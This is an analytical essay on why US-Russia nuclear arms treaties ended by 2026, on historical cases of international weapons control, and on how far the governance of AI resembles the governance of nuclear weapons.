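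The treaty probably limited the spread of nuclear weapons, though by less than the membership figures suggest. The sixfold difference Fuhrmann and Lupu found would be surprising if the treaty had done nothing, because hidden bias would have to be large to explain all of it. But the treaty worked best on countries that were also afraid of losing an alliance or trade with the United States. North Korea, which had neither, left the treaty and built a bomb.

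## Why most of the treaties ended, and what their end shows

Since 5 February 2026, no treaty has limited how many nuclear weapons the United States and Russia may deploy. Several early agreements are still in force, including the 1963 test ban and the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but they never required either country to hold fewer weapons. The ABM Treaty, the INF Treaty and New START did restrict weapons that one side or the other wanted, and all three have ended.

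### The withdrawals of 2002 and 2019

In December 2001 President George W. Bush gave six months' notice that the United States would leave the ABM Treaty, which limited each side to one small missile-defence site. He said the treaty belonged to a rivalry that was over and stopped the country from defending itself against terrorists and hostile states that had a few missiles. President Vladimir Putin called the decision a mistake but said it did not threaten Russia's security. The day after the withdrawal took effect, Russia abandoned START II, a 1993 treaty that would have banned MIRVs on land-based missiles but had never come into force.

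No arms race immediately followed the withdrawal. Three weeks before it took effect, Bush and Putin had signed a very short treaty to cut each country's deployed long-range warheads to between 1,700 and 2,200. The slower effects are harder to measure. In *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026*, Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026) judge that Russia is replacing its Soviet-era weapons partly because its leaders have long believed that American defences could one day undermine their ability to retaliate. McNamara had predicted this kind of reaction. But Russia also wanted prestige, equality with the United States and compensation for its weaker conventional forces, so missile defence cannot explain the whole programme.

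The INF Treaty, which banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles of intermediate range, ended in a dispute over cheating. In 2014 the Obama administration accused Russia of testing a forbidden cruise missile, the 9M729. Russia denied it. The accusation was one reason President Donald Trump withdrew in 2019. In early 2026, photographs of debris confirmed that Russia had fired the missile at Ukraine.

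### New START and Russia's suspension

Presidents Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev signed New START in 2010. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* sets out its limits: 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers, including those not in use. The launcher limit was meant to stop either side from keeping spare launchers for a sudden expansion. Each bomber counted as one warhead, however many it could carry. The treaty took effect in February 2011 for ten years, with the option of one five-year extension. In 2020 Trump offered a shorter extension if Russia accepted new checks and a freeze on warheads, and Russia refused. President Joe Biden agreed to the full five years soon after taking office.

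Inspections under the treaty stopped in March 2020 because of the Covid-19 pandemic. In August 2022, six months after invading Ukraine, Russia refused to resume them, and in early 2023 Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty. He said Russia would return only if the United States stopped supporting Ukraine and if Britain and France joined future talks. That March, a senior Russian diplomat said Moscow had stopped sharing information about its nuclear forces, including notices of missile tests (Isachenkov, 2023, *Russia stops sharing missile test info with US, opens drills*). The United States then withheld its own data.

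In its last declaration, from September 2022, Russia reported 1,549 deployed warheads, one below the limit. The State Department later judged that Russia may have gone slightly over the limit during parts of 2024 but had not exceeded it on a large scale. Without inspectors, American satellites and sensors could therefore rule out a large violation but not a small one.

In September 2025 Putin offered to keep to New START's main limits for one more year, without inspections, if the United States did the same. Trump said this sounded like a good idea but did not formally reply. The Arms Control Association's *Trump on New START* (2026) reports that he told the New York Times in January, "If it expires, it expires." He wanted a better agreement, probably with more countries.

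According to the Federation of American Scientists, the expiry of New START left long-range weapons without a treaty cap for the first time since 1972. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) cites Gottemoeller's objection that there was already a long gap before START I, because the SALT I freeze ran out in 1977 and SALT II never came into force. Both governments observed the SALT II limits for part of that gap, so informal restraint has worked before, but in those years they also had the ABM Treaty, agreed counting rules and a commission that dealt with complaints.

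### From Abu Dhabi to Shenzhen

On the day New START expired, the news site Axios reported that American and Russian negotiators in Abu Dhabi had discussed keeping to the treaty's limits for six months while they began new talks. *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (Liang, 2026) reports that Putin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, confirmed the discussions but American officials did not. When a reporter asked the White House spokeswoman whether the two governments had agreed to keep the limits, she replied, "Not to my knowledge" (quoted in Hürriyet Daily News, *US urges three-way Russia, China nuclear deal, after treaty ends*). Lewis and Stein pointed out that such an understanding would have no inspections or agreed definitions, so each government could decide for itself what counted.

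On 11 February the Russian foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, said Russia would observe the limits only as long as the United States did, but the two governments did not start negotiating. On 28 September Peskov complained that talks should have begun "yesterday". DeCamp (2026), in *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*, noted no sign by then that either country was deploying extra warheads or launchers. Peskov's complaint was only partly fair, because Moscow had conditions of its own. Three weeks later the deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, said Russia saw no basis for resuming talks with Washington on strategic stability, according to *Рябков* (2026) in the Russian newspaper Vedomosti.

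Members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, who meet every few years to review it, were also struggling to agree. In May 2026 their conference ended without a joint statement for the third time in a row. The Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) traces much of the deadlock to a sentence saying that Iran could never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons. The United States insisted on the sentence, while Iran rejected it and objected that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on Iranian nuclear sites that were under international inspection.

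The conference's president, Do Hung Viet, called the third failure "disastrous for this regime", but the treaty remains in force and delegates generally supported it. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, points out that each of the two earlier failures also resulted from a single regional dispute, in 2015 over a proposed zone free of weapons of mass destruction in the Middle East and in 2022 over Russia's occupation of a Ukrainian nuclear power plant. These failures are evidence more of bad relations between particular governments than of a general wish to build nuclear weapons.

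Trump, Putin and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, met in Shenzhen on 19 November. They reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing proliferation, but set no limits or timetable. Putin admitted afterwards that the declaration was not ambitious and that nobody would have to comply with it, as Renshaw and Hunnicutt (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*.

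Reagan and Gorbachev had said the same about nuclear war in 1985. The arms control scholar Jeffrey Lewis notes in *The 700 Club* (2026) that the United States, Russia and China had repeated it with Britain and France in January 2022, weeks before Russia invaded Ukraine. Only the promise of a dialogue was new, and the next day Ryabkov said there were no grounds to expect formal talks between two countries or three, according to Kommersant's *Рябков* (2026).

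### China, Ukraine and Washington

American officials say New START no longer suited a world with three large arsenals. Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's senior arms control official, called a treaty with only one other nuclear power "simply inappropriate in 2026" (quoted by RFE/RL). China has more than 600 warheads and is on course to have more than 1,000 by 2030, according to Lewis. It has deployed about 400 land-based long-range missiles and has launchers for 550. Chinese officials answer that the United States and Russia should make cuts first, because their arsenals are still far larger.

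A third arsenal makes equal limits harder to agree on. Suppose Russia has 1,550 deployed warheads, China has 600, and American planners want as many as both combined, or 2,150. If Russia insists on equality with the United States, it also builds up to 2,150. The Americans then want 2,750, so no number satisfies both governments.

But a country needs a secure second strike to deter its rivals, not as many warheads as all of them combined. The United States has a better reason to want more warheads if it intends to destroy Chinese missiles in their silos. Assuming two warheads per silo, it would need two hundred more for every hundred silos China adds.

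China's growth helps explain why Washington did not want another long treaty with Russia alone, but it is a less convincing reason for ignoring Putin's offer of a one-year extension. Gottemoeller told senators that such an extension "would not prejudice any of the vital steps" of the American response to China, according to The War Zone's *What the Sunset of Key U.S.-Russia Nuclear Deal Could Mean*. It would also have given the United States time to prepare before Russia was free to add warheads.

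DiNanno's other complaint was about the weapons New START did not cover, which included Russia's short-range weapons and some of its newer systems, such as a nuclear-powered cruise missile and a nuclear-armed underwater drone. He called the Russian lead in short-range weapons an "intolerable disadvantage". The lead is real, but the Senate knew about it when it approved New START in 2010. Kristensen and colleagues report that the American government's estimate of Russia's short-range weapons has since fallen from 2,000–4,000 to 1,000–2,000. If the estimates are right, the disadvantage has shrunk, so it cannot explain why the treaty became unacceptable.

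The United States is also planning Golden Dome, a missile shield that New START did not limit. It would have several layers, some of them in space. The Federation of American Scientists considers it incompatible with both sides accepting that they are vulnerable, and suggests that Washington might trade the shield's more ambitious parts for Chinese concessions.

Opposition to New START had been growing in Washington for years. In 2023 members of the House Armed Services Committee called Biden's extension of the treaty "naive". That year a bipartisan commission recommended a range of options for expanding American forces, and in 2024 a Biden official said an increase might become necessary. In July 2025 Congress provided $62 million to reopen submarine launch tubes the Navy had disabled to comply with New START, with work to start after 1 March 2026. Congress was therefore preparing for the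 end of the treaty's limits before Putin made his offer. In Sputnik's *New START Treaty Not Extended* (2026), a Russian state media report, Russia's envoy in Geneva, Gennady Gatilov, blamed the expiry on an American wish to use spare capacity.

The war in Ukraine explains Russia's behaviour better than America's. For decades the two governments had tried to keep arms control separate from their other quarrels, though they did not always succeed, as when the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan. Ryabkov rejected that separation outright in 2023, and two days before the treaty expired he said that talks would require "far-reaching shifts" in American policy towards Russia. China took a similar position in 2024, when it suspended nuclear talks with the United States over arms sales to Taiwan and trade restrictions. Yet Putin offered to keep the limits on numbers while the war was still going on.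 The war helps explain why inspections never resumed and data exchanges ended, but the limits might have lasted at least another year if Trump had accepted the offer.

### Agreements of convenience

Pessimists can say that each treaty lasted until a government wanted something the treaty prohibited. The United States wanted missile defences, Russia wanted an intermediate-range missile, and the United States later wanted the freedom to deploy more warheads. The history fits Gray's paradox quite well. Bush and Putin agreed to cuts easily when they were on good terms, but Russia refused to let inspections resume once the two countries were on opposite sides of a war.

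Optimists emphasise how much the treaties achieved before they ended. The Arms Control Association's *The Growing Push to Halt and Reverse the New Nuclear Arms Race* (2026) calls several of the lost agreements "very effective" and says governments violated them, abandoned them or let them expire. Albertson (2026), in *New START might be dead, but legally binding arms control isn’t*, sees almost fifty years of progress up to 2010. He wants another treaty with Russia that concentrates on inspections and information instead of numerical limits.

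The fact that leaders chose to end the treaties does little to support the optimists, because pessimists already think that treaties depend on such choices. But the endings do not prove that the treaties were useless, because a ban that lasts thirty years can prevent countries from building many weapons before any of them leaves it.

The way Russia broke its commitments is better evidence that treaties constrained governments. Russia could have left the INF Treaty openly after six months' notice, as the United States had left the ABM Treaty. Instead it denied for years that its missile violated the treaty, presumably because an open withdrawal would have freed the United States to build such missiles too. In 2023 Putin suspended New START but did not withdraw from it, and said that Russia would still observe its limits. He may well have wanted to escape inspections while keeping the United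 States bound. If so, he thought the treaty was restraining the United States.

### What future deployments would show

Both countries can deploy more warheads without building new ones, because they have many in storage and unused room on their missiles and bombers. The figures below come mainly from the Federation of American Scientists, and the Russian timings from Kristensen and colleagues.

| Force | Possible extra warheads | Time needed |
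|---|---|---|
| American bombers | Up to 800 | Days or weeks for those stored at bomber bases |
| American submarines | 400–500 in practice, 800–900 at most | Many months |
| American land-based missiles | Up to 400 | Probably several years |
| Russian bombers | Hundreds | Hours or days |
| Russian submarines | 200–300 | Months |
| Russian land-based missiles | About 400 | Several years |

The United States has more room than Russia to add deployed warheads. *Life after New START* (russianforces) estimates that the United States could go from 1,550 to about 3,500, while Kristensen and colleagues think Russia could increase its total by up to 60 percent. Gottemoeller nevertheless warned the Senate that Russia could pull ahead early in a race.

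The apparent restraint of the first few months is weak evidence, because most of these changes take longer and outsiders cannot easily see how many warheads a submarine carries. The next few years should reveal more. Knox (2026), in *Nuclear Weapons Without Limits*, warned that deployed forces could double within a few years. If both countries add several hundred warheads, New START was probably holding them back by the end, though pessimists could reply that the treaty ended as soon as it began to restrain them.

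If neither country adds many weapons, the result will be harder to interpret. Each may be holding back because the other is, which would support Schelling's idea that rivals can restrain themselves without a treaty. Or neither may want more weapons, in which case the old limits did little to restrain them. An expansion by one side would be the best test. If the other side quickly followed after years of restraint, its restraint had probably depended on its rival's.

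Lewis expects China's growth to push the United States to add weapons, and Russia to follow. If Russia greatly expanded its arsenal before the United States added any weapons, that would count against this prediction and support Dodge's claim that Russia does not build mainly in response to the United States. Putin is due to consider in 2027 whether to keep observing the limits.

Lewis proposes that the United States, Russia and China each pledge to deploy no more than 700 long-range missiles and bombers combined. When the United States and Russia last exchanged data, they had 659 and 540. Lewis estimates that China has about 492, or 642 if it fills all its launchers. None of the three would have to cut its forces, and they could use satellites to count each other's missiles and bombers. Like the 1972 freeze, the pledge would not limit warheads. Lewis accepts this because he wants the pledge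 mainly to allow time for talks.

Without data exchanges, outside estimates of Russian warheads will become less reliable every year, so the first clear sign of a buildup may be something a satellite can photograph, such as new silos, even if crews have already been loading extra warheads onto existing missiles.

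## When new technologies have led to new institutions

Governments left the arms treaties when they wanted weapons that the treaties prohibited, which suggests that no state will give up control of anything it needs for its safety. Some theorists think a dangerous enough technology can change this. A state normally refuses foreign inspectors, or a foreign say over its armed forces, because it expects to be safer on its own. If a new weapon lets a rival destroy the state within an hour, however well armed it is, independence protects it less, and its leaders may accept arrangements they would once have rejected.

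### Deudney's case for world government without a world state

The political scientist Daniel Deudney develops this idea most fully as a theory in *Bounding Power* (2007). He argues that people are insecure both in anarchy, where nobody can stop neighbours from attacking each other, and in a strict hierarchy, where nobody can stop the ruler from attacking the subjects. To be safe, people must avoid both conditions across an area that grows with the reach of weapons. That area might have been one region when armies marched on foot, but it is the whole planet now that missiles can cross an ocean in half an hour.

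In the interview *On Wells, World Government, and Our Possibly Dystopian Space Future*, Deudney (2016) argues that because people everywhere can now destroy each other, we should expect either a catastrophic war or some kind of authoritative world government. But larger states usually formed when one group conquered the others or several groups united against an outsider, and he says neither route works anymore. Nuclear weapons make a rival easy to destroy but very hard to conquer, and humanity as a whole has no outside enemy.

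Deudney proposes a world government without a world state. Countries would cut their forces, make them slower to use, and bind each other with restraints that gradually gained authority, rather than give all the weapons to one central ruler. For example, a global agency might hold part of the launch codes for each country's missiles and release it only under agreed conditions. He sees existing arms control as an early stage of this project, whereas Schelling wanted it only to make deterrence safer.

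The historian Campbell Craig, in *Solving the Nuclear Dilemma*, objects that such a system would be too weak to disarm a great power that defied it. Russia and China would also reject it because they would see it as disguised American rule, much as Stalin saw the Baruch Plan. Craig concludes that only a world state with a monopoly on such weapons would solve the problem, but he accepts that countries would not join one that a single power dominated. He adds that institutions constrain the nuclear powers no more than they did sixty years ago. He overlooks the inspections under the INF Treaty and START I, though those were agreements between two governments, and either could withdraw.

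Deudney's main claim is about what safety requires, and he sets no date for the war or the world government, so eighty years without either cannot refute it. The historical record can test the more modest claim that higher stakes change what governments will accept, but Deudney has become less sure of that. He once expected the use of a nuclear weapon to shock governments into reform. By 2016 he thought it might lead to more arms racing and further nuclear use.

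### The world federalists

Many people drew similar conclusions soon after Hiroshima. In February 1947, 327 delegates met in Asheville, North Carolina, to form the United World Federalists. Their declaration, quoted in *The U.S. Campaign for Democratic World Federation* (Flax, 2022), called for a world government with "direct jurisdiction over the individual". A world court could then try the people who prepared a war, whereas the United Nations could only put pressure on their whole country.

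By 1949 the organisation had 720 chapters and nearly 50,000 members, according to *JFK, One World or None* (Wofford and Daley, 2014). In June of that year, 91 members of the House, including John F. Kennedy and Gerald Ford, and 21 senators sponsored a resolution that would have made developing the United Nations into a world federation "a fundamental objective" of American foreign policy.

These accounts come from supporters. Harris Wofford founded the movement's student wing, and Bob Flax directs the organisation that succeeded the United World Federalists. They disagree slightly on how many state legislatures backed the idea. Flax counts 23, while Wofford and Daley say more than half of the 48 at the time. The support was also weaker than it sounds, because politicians could sponsor the congressional resolution at little risk. It referred to "defined and limited powers" without specifying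 which powers the United States would give up or when.

The public had largely stopped debating world federation by the early 1950s. Deudney (2024) points out in *Nuclear One-Worldisms, Planetary Vulnerability and Whole Earth Security* that such thinking flourished before anyone had built a hydrogen bomb or a large arsenal. This timing counts against the claim that greater danger alone produces support, because the danger grew in the 1950s while the debate faded. A more destructive weapon also makes it more dangerous to trust a rival who might cheat. Craig quotes the American Joint Chiefs of Staff, who thought in 1946 that even a "99% guarantee" against cheating would not be good enough.

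### Aircraft: from a world air force to common standards

Between the world wars, some British and American reformers had hopes for aviation that they later transferred to atomic energy. Zaidi's *Technological Internationalism and World Order* (2021) describes plans for an international organisation to regulate or even own the world's aircraft. The most radical plans would have transferred airlines as well as air forces to the League of Nations, because airliners could serve as bombers. An international air force would then have punished aggressors, and by the mid-1930s some supporters were willing to let it bomb them.

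Zaidi argues that these plans came from enthusiasm for flying and confidence in British air power as well as fear of bombing. The 1944 blueprint for the United Nations included an international air force. The UN Charter still provides for one, but *Technological Internationalism and World Order* notes that governments never formed it.

By contrast, a civil aviation conference in Chicago in November 1944 dropped a plan for international ownership. Australia and New Zealand had proposed that an international body own and operate the main long-distance routes. *Drakeford to Forde* (1944), a cable from the Australian delegate Arthur Drakeford to his government, reports that Brazil responded with an amendment endorsing this as an objective. The amendment added that the conference was not united enough to achieve it. A reporter quoted in Papers Past's *Aviation Control* called the plan "eloquently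 proposed and just as eloquently buried". Only Australia and New Zealand voted against dropping it.

On 7 December, according to the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), 52 states signed the Chicago Convention, which provided for ICAO's creation. The convention confirms that each country controls its own airspace, and pairs of governments trade the rights to fly particular routes, as Flying's *Commercial Aviation Turns 80* (2024) explains. ICAO writes common technical standards, but a government that does not follow one only has to notify the others.

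States therefore gave up very little authority, and the arrangement has lasted for more than eighty years because air traffic rules are mostly a coordination problem. An airline gains nothing by secretly using different rules from everyone else, whereas a country may gain a great deal by secretly building a forbidden weapon. The Chicago conference succeeded by leaving out the military problem that the interwar reformers had wanted to solve.

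### What governments let the atomic agency do

In December 1953 Eisenhower proposed an international agency that would receive uranium from the nuclear powers and make it available for peaceful uses. In *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, Elisabeth Röhrlich finds mixed motives behind this "Atoms for Peace" plan. Eisenhower wanted to share civilian technology and limit the spread of weapons, but he also wanted to make nuclear technology respectable, draw public attention away from the bomb and shape the new international order. Governments founded the International Atomic Energy Agency in 1957, twelve years after Hiroshima. Röhrlich argues that it is too simple to say the shock of the bombings persuaded leaders to stop the spread of nuclear weapons.

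At first, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency could check only the plants and materials that a government had placed under the agency's supervision, often as a condition of buying them from abroad. The Non-Proliferation Treaty later extended these checks to all nuclear material in member states without nuclear weapons. The agency cannot force its way into a plant or punish anyone. If inspectors find that material is missing, the agency's board can report the country to the UN Security Council, where a veto can block any response.

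Countries without the bomb gave up real control, while those with it gave up almost none. In Röhrlich's account, governments chose the instruments they could agree on over the most reliable ones. Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, accepts that Atoms for Peace probably sped up the spread of nuclear weapons, although the program also produced much of the system that now limits that spread. The history of the International Atomic Energy Agency still gives Deudney some support, because the agency began with weak powers and acquired stronger ones within about fifteen years.

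### Space, germs and genes

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bans weapons of mass destruction in orbit and military bases on the Moon. The Soviet Union had first tried to link a space agreement to limits on shorter-range missiles. The treaty created no agency, though it lets members visit one another's installations on the Moon. Agreeing to these visits required no disclosure at the time, because no country had installations there. Missiles that only pass through space on the way to their targets remained legal, so neither superpower needed the orbital weapons it agreed to forgo.

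*Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (Scharre and Lamberth, 2022), a study of attempts to limit weapons since ancient times, describes the talks that led to a 1971 ban on nuclear weapons on the seabed. The Soviet Union wanted every installation on the ocean floor open to inspection. The United States refused because it had sensors there for tracking submarines.

Biological weapons were a harder test, because laboratories can make them in secret. Nixon ended the American programme in 1969, partly because his officials thought such weapons had little military use. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention bans developing, producing and stockpiling them, but it has no inspectors. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The Soviet government signed while building a new generation of biological weapons, and it continued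 this huge secret programme into the 1990s. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft agreement that would have added inspections.

Scharre and Lamberth rate this convention "generally successful, with some exceptions". That seems generous, since one of the two superpowers violated it for two decades. Most governments seem to have kept their promise, but many of them probably did not want such weapons anyway.

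Biologists restrained their own work on recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms. In 1974 a group led by the American biochemist Paul Berg asked colleagues around the world to suspend certain experiments until they understood the risks better. In February 1975 about 140 scientists met at Asilomar, California, and agreed to resume most of the work, with stricter precautions for experiments they judged riskier. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, issued guidelines for the work it paid for.

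Asilomar produced no international body, and no government gave up authority to another. The researchers who kept to the pause were a fairly small group who knew one another and depended on public money. A scientist who complied might lose a discovery to a competitor, which is a much smaller risk than losing a war.

### Why gas stayed in storage while cities burned

Governments tried to limit poison gas and aerial bombing before they knew much about either. In 1899 the European powers banned projectiles that spread asphyxiating gas and, for five years, projectiles dropped from balloons. In 1907 they renewed the balloon ban and prohibited the bombardment of undefended towns. Both efforts failed in the First World War. In April 1915 Germany released 170 tons of chlorine at Ypres, in Belgium, and argued that the ban did not apply because the gas came from canisters rather than projectiles. German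 airships began bombing cities within weeks of the outbreak of war.

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of gas. The main powers still entered the Second World War with large stocks of it, but they hardly used it on the battlefield against enemies who could retaliate with gas. Bombing killed hundreds of thousands of civilians in the same war.

The governments had wanted to limit bombing too. In September 1939 Roosevelt asked them not to bomb civilians, and Britain, France and Germany all agreed. Germany then bombed Warsaw and claimed that the city was not "undefended". But Hitler ordered his air force to attack only military targets in Britain, which could retaliate. British aircraft aimed at German factories and railways but often missed and hit the surrounding cities. On 24 August 1940 some German bombers lost their way at night and bombed central London by mistake. Britain bombed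 Berlin in return, and both sides soon gave up their restraint.

Scharre and Lamberth attribute most of the difference to simplicity. They cite Schelling's observation that two enemies can settle on "no gas" without talking, while "some gas" raises questions about where and against whom. The rules for bombing were like "some gas" because they allowed attacks on a factory but not on the houses beside it. Leaders could also keep gas locked in depots, but they could not stop a lost bomber crew from making a mistake.

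This argument is persuasive, but it probably understates how much military hopes for each weapon mattered. The head of the Royal Air Force had claimed that bombing did twenty times as much damage to morale as to buildings, and Britain had invested heavily in long-range bombers. Gas had killed about 90,000 people in the First World War, less than 1 percent of the dead, and had not changed the outcome. By 1939 generals knew that troops with masks could survive it.

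The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 went much further than the Geneva Protocol. Members must destroy their stocks under the supervision of an international organisation, admit its inspectors to civilian chemical plants and accept short-notice inspections if another member demands them. To protect secrets, members may cover equipment that has nothing to do with chemical weapons. By 2022 inspectors had verified the destruction of 99 percent of declared stocks. Syria still used gas on its own people after joining the convention, as it had before.

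### Desirability and feasibility

Scharre and Lamberth group the factors behind successful arms control into desirability and feasibility. The desirability of arms control depends on the balance between a weapon's military value and its horror, which includes cruelty, danger to civilians and the power to upset the political order or start a war. Feasibility depends on how clearly the rules separate what is allowed from what is not, whether countries can comply in practice, whether they can check that others comply, and how many countries must take part.

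Submarines show why the ability to comply matters. A 1930 treaty required them to warn merchant ships before attacking and to ensure the safety of the crews. A submarine that surfaced to give a warning was easy to ram or shoot, and it had no room for survivors. Every side abandoned the rules in the Second World War, the United States within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor.

Applied to the other weapons, the criteria come out roughly like this:

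| Weapon | Military value | Clear line? | Can rivals check? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bombing of cities | High, in the eyes of air forces | No | Attacks are visible, intentions are not | Restraint collapsed in 1940 |
| Poison gas | Low against protected troops | Yes | Use is visible; stocks need inspectors | Mostly kept, with serious violations |
| Biological weapons | Low to Washington, higher to Moscow | Yes for weapons, less so for research | Poorly | Large secret Soviet programme |
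| Nuclear weapons in orbit | Low, since missiles could do the same job | Yes | Launches are visible | Kept |
| Nuclear weapons in general | Very high | Yes | Well for civilian plants, poorly for warheads | Slower spread; large arsenals remained |

Military value best distinguishes these cases. The great powers let an international body supervise the destruction of their chemical weapons, which they could manage without, but kept their nuclear weapons, which are far more destructive. This is nearly the opposite of what the argument from high stakes predicts. When a technology threatens a country's survival, the country has a reason to want limits on everyone, but it is also least willing to give up its own weapons.

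The criteria explain past cases better than they would have predicted them. Nobody knew in 1899 how useful gas or aircraft would be, and in 1972 the two superpowers apparently disagreed about the value of biological weapons. Scharre and Lamberth acknowledge that a weapon's value is hard to judge while the technology is new. The reasoning can also become circular if a weapon is called unimportant because governments agreed to ban it. Gas, for instance, had some military value, since even the threat of it forces soldiers to fight in masks, which slows them down and worsens their aim.

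### Are the successes over-sampled?

People who look for precedents tend to pick famous institutions. Vermeer says he chose his four technologies, which include nuclear power and genetic engineering, mainly because influential people were already proposing them as models. Yet according to Röhrlich, every major innovation since the telegraph has prompted calls for new international laws and organisations. Suppose that a hundred technologies had prompted such calls and ten had led to a strong institution. Someone who studied only those ten might find that they all began with a public scare. But if the other ninety had also begun with one, scares would not explain why only ten led to strong institutions.

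Scharre and Lamberth reduce this problem by also listing failures. Their summary has 44 entries, and they give an outcome for 41. By their descriptions, about 26 of these were wholly or largely successful and six failed outright. The other nine had mixed results, lasted only briefly or eventually collapsed. Three entries regulated how armies could use a weapon but did not ban it, and none was a clear success.

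A success rate of more than 60 percent still overstates how well arms control works. The list covers only weapons that somebody tried to limit, and Scharre and Lamberth acknowledge that states usually compete without any limits. It omits cyber weapons, which governments have discussed at the UN since the late 1990s, agreeing only on voluntary norms. It also counts chemical weapons several times, under different agreements. It counts as successes both the ban on weapons on the Moon and SALT I and SALT II, although warheads multiplied under the SALT agreements. Downs and colleagues warned that governments easily comply with agreements that require only what they would have done anyway, and the same caution applies to these successes.

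Comparing similar cases is more informative than counting cases. Britain and Germany used bombers but withheld gas in the same war, so their characters and how much they hated each other cannot explain the difference.

Governments have also restricted firearms. In 1523 Henry VIII of England banned anyone who earned less than £100 a year from owning a gun. When he went to war with France in 1543, he opened gun ownership to every male aged 16 or over. In Japan, the Tokugawa government brought the country's gunsmiths together in one city from 1607 and ordered very few guns from them. Firearms remained scarce there for about 250 years. Both governments wanted to keep guns away from people who might threaten them, but Japan was at peace at home and had no strong neighbour to fear. It modernised its forces soon after American warships arrived in 1853. In both countries the prospect of a foreign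 enemy ended the restraint, which suggests that danger alone may not produce restraint.

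## How far AI resembles nuclear weapons as something to govern

Governments have most readily given up weapons that they had little use for and could see their rivals giving up too. Artificial intelligence seems unlikely to meet either condition. People who want to control it still turn to nuclear history, because nuclear weapons were also valuable and hard to inspect, yet governments managed to limit them somewhat. Röhrlich recounts that in May 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told the US Senate that the International Atomic Energy Agency was a precedent for regulating technology.

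*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Some cover the 1940s, when nobody yet knew what the bomb would mean. Others deal with strategy between rival states, with treaties and international agencies, or with safety rules inside one country. The works on domestic rules are the most optimistic, but they draw more on the regulation of power stations and aircraft than on arms control. One of their recommendations is to require developers to show in advance that their work keeps certain risks below a set limit.

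Hatz concludes that nuclear history can be useful even where the technologies differ. Researchers can borrow concepts such as deterrence and adapt them. Stafford and colleagues, for instance, combined models of a nuclear arms race and a patent race, and found that spending on safety could increase the danger by encouraging developers to deploy immature systems sooner. Researchers can also draw warnings from nuclear history. The philosopher Toby Ord points out that Soviet spies got through the Manhattan Project's security, so AI developers should not put off safety work in the hope that secrecy will keep competitors behind. Equally bold plans for AI are also easier to discuss because officials once seriously considered putting atomic energy under an international authority.

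Hatz's review is good evidence of how researchers use the comparison, but weaker evidence that using it leads to better policy. The review included only works that engaged with a nuclear case or theory and made recommendations for AI, so writers who thought the comparison worthless were unlikely to qualify. Citing a precedent such as the Baruch Plan, which failed, can also make a bold plan seem respectable without making it more workable. Whether particular nuclear lessons apply to AI depends on what the two technologies have in common.

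### Telling military from civilian uses

Nearly every weapon is related to some civilian technology. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) argue that arms control depends on how easily an outsider can tell military uses from civilian ones and how widely armies and businesses use the technology, and that having civilian uses does not by itself prevent it.

Outsiders can tell military and civilian versions of a technology apart more easily if the military version looks different, comes from a different production process or sits in different places, and if converting a civilian version takes a long time. A warship has guns and armour that a freighter lacks, but a plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, so inspectors have to go inside. When a technology is widely used, an inspector who comes to check one thing also sees others. A visitor to a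 drone factory, for example, may learn about many drones that no treaty covers. Both properties affect the trade-off between transparency and security, because how easily the versions can be told apart determines how much inspectors need to see, and how widely the technology is used determines how much harm they could do with what they learn.

Vaynman and Volpe tested the idea on 24 technologies that states have used as weapons or to carry weapons. Some changed over time, so the study has 29 cases.

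| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | 2 cases, including long-range missiles after 1970. Agreements with various kinds of monitoring | 16 cases, including warships and aircraft. Many agreements, without inspectors or with tight limits on them |
| **Hard to tell apart** | 6 cases, including nuclear and chemical technology. Some agreements, often with intrusive inspections | 5 cases, including drones and cyber weapons. Almost no agreements |

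Civilian and military nuclear programmes are hard to tell apart, but nuclear technology has few uses. American intelligence officials wrote in 1963 that the early stages of a plutonium weapons programme were "scarcely distinguishable from a purely peaceful program". The Non-Proliferation Treaty therefore required inspections inside civilian plants. Governments could tolerate these inspections because nuclear plants are separate from the rest of the economy, and inspecting them reveals little about a country's tanks or aircraft. In 1967 West German officials worried that the Soviets would use the inspections to steal nuclear industrial secrets, but mentioned no wider military risk. They also saw an advantage in letting Moscow confirm that West Germany had no secret bomb programme.

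Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall into what they call the "dead zone", where technologies are widely used and their military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart. Software that picks out vehicles in satellite images could serve a city planner or an artillery officer, and an inspector might have to study its inner workings to find out which. An army may also use similar software for supply, intelligence and targeting, and companies may sell products based on it, so an inspector who saw enough to identify the software's use would probably also learn a great deal about other military work and commercial products.

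The best evidence for the dead zone comes from anti-satellite weapons. In the 1960s satellites did only a few jobs, and American intelligence could usually tell what each Soviet one was for. By the late 1970s a spacecraft able to dock with a satellite and repair it could also wreck it. Armed forces and businesses had both come to depend on satellites. The superpowers tried to negotiate limits on anti-satellite weapons three times between 1978 and 1989 and failed each time. The Soviets wanted a ban to cover the American Space Shuttle, which the Americans regarded as a civilian vehicle. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that inspections thorough enough to verify compliance with a ban might reveal too much.

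The same governments signed SALT II in 1979 and the INF Treaty in 1987, so hostility alone cannot explain the failure. The comparison is good but imperfect, because Reagan wanted a missile shield, which gave his administration a separate reason to avoid limits on weapons in space.

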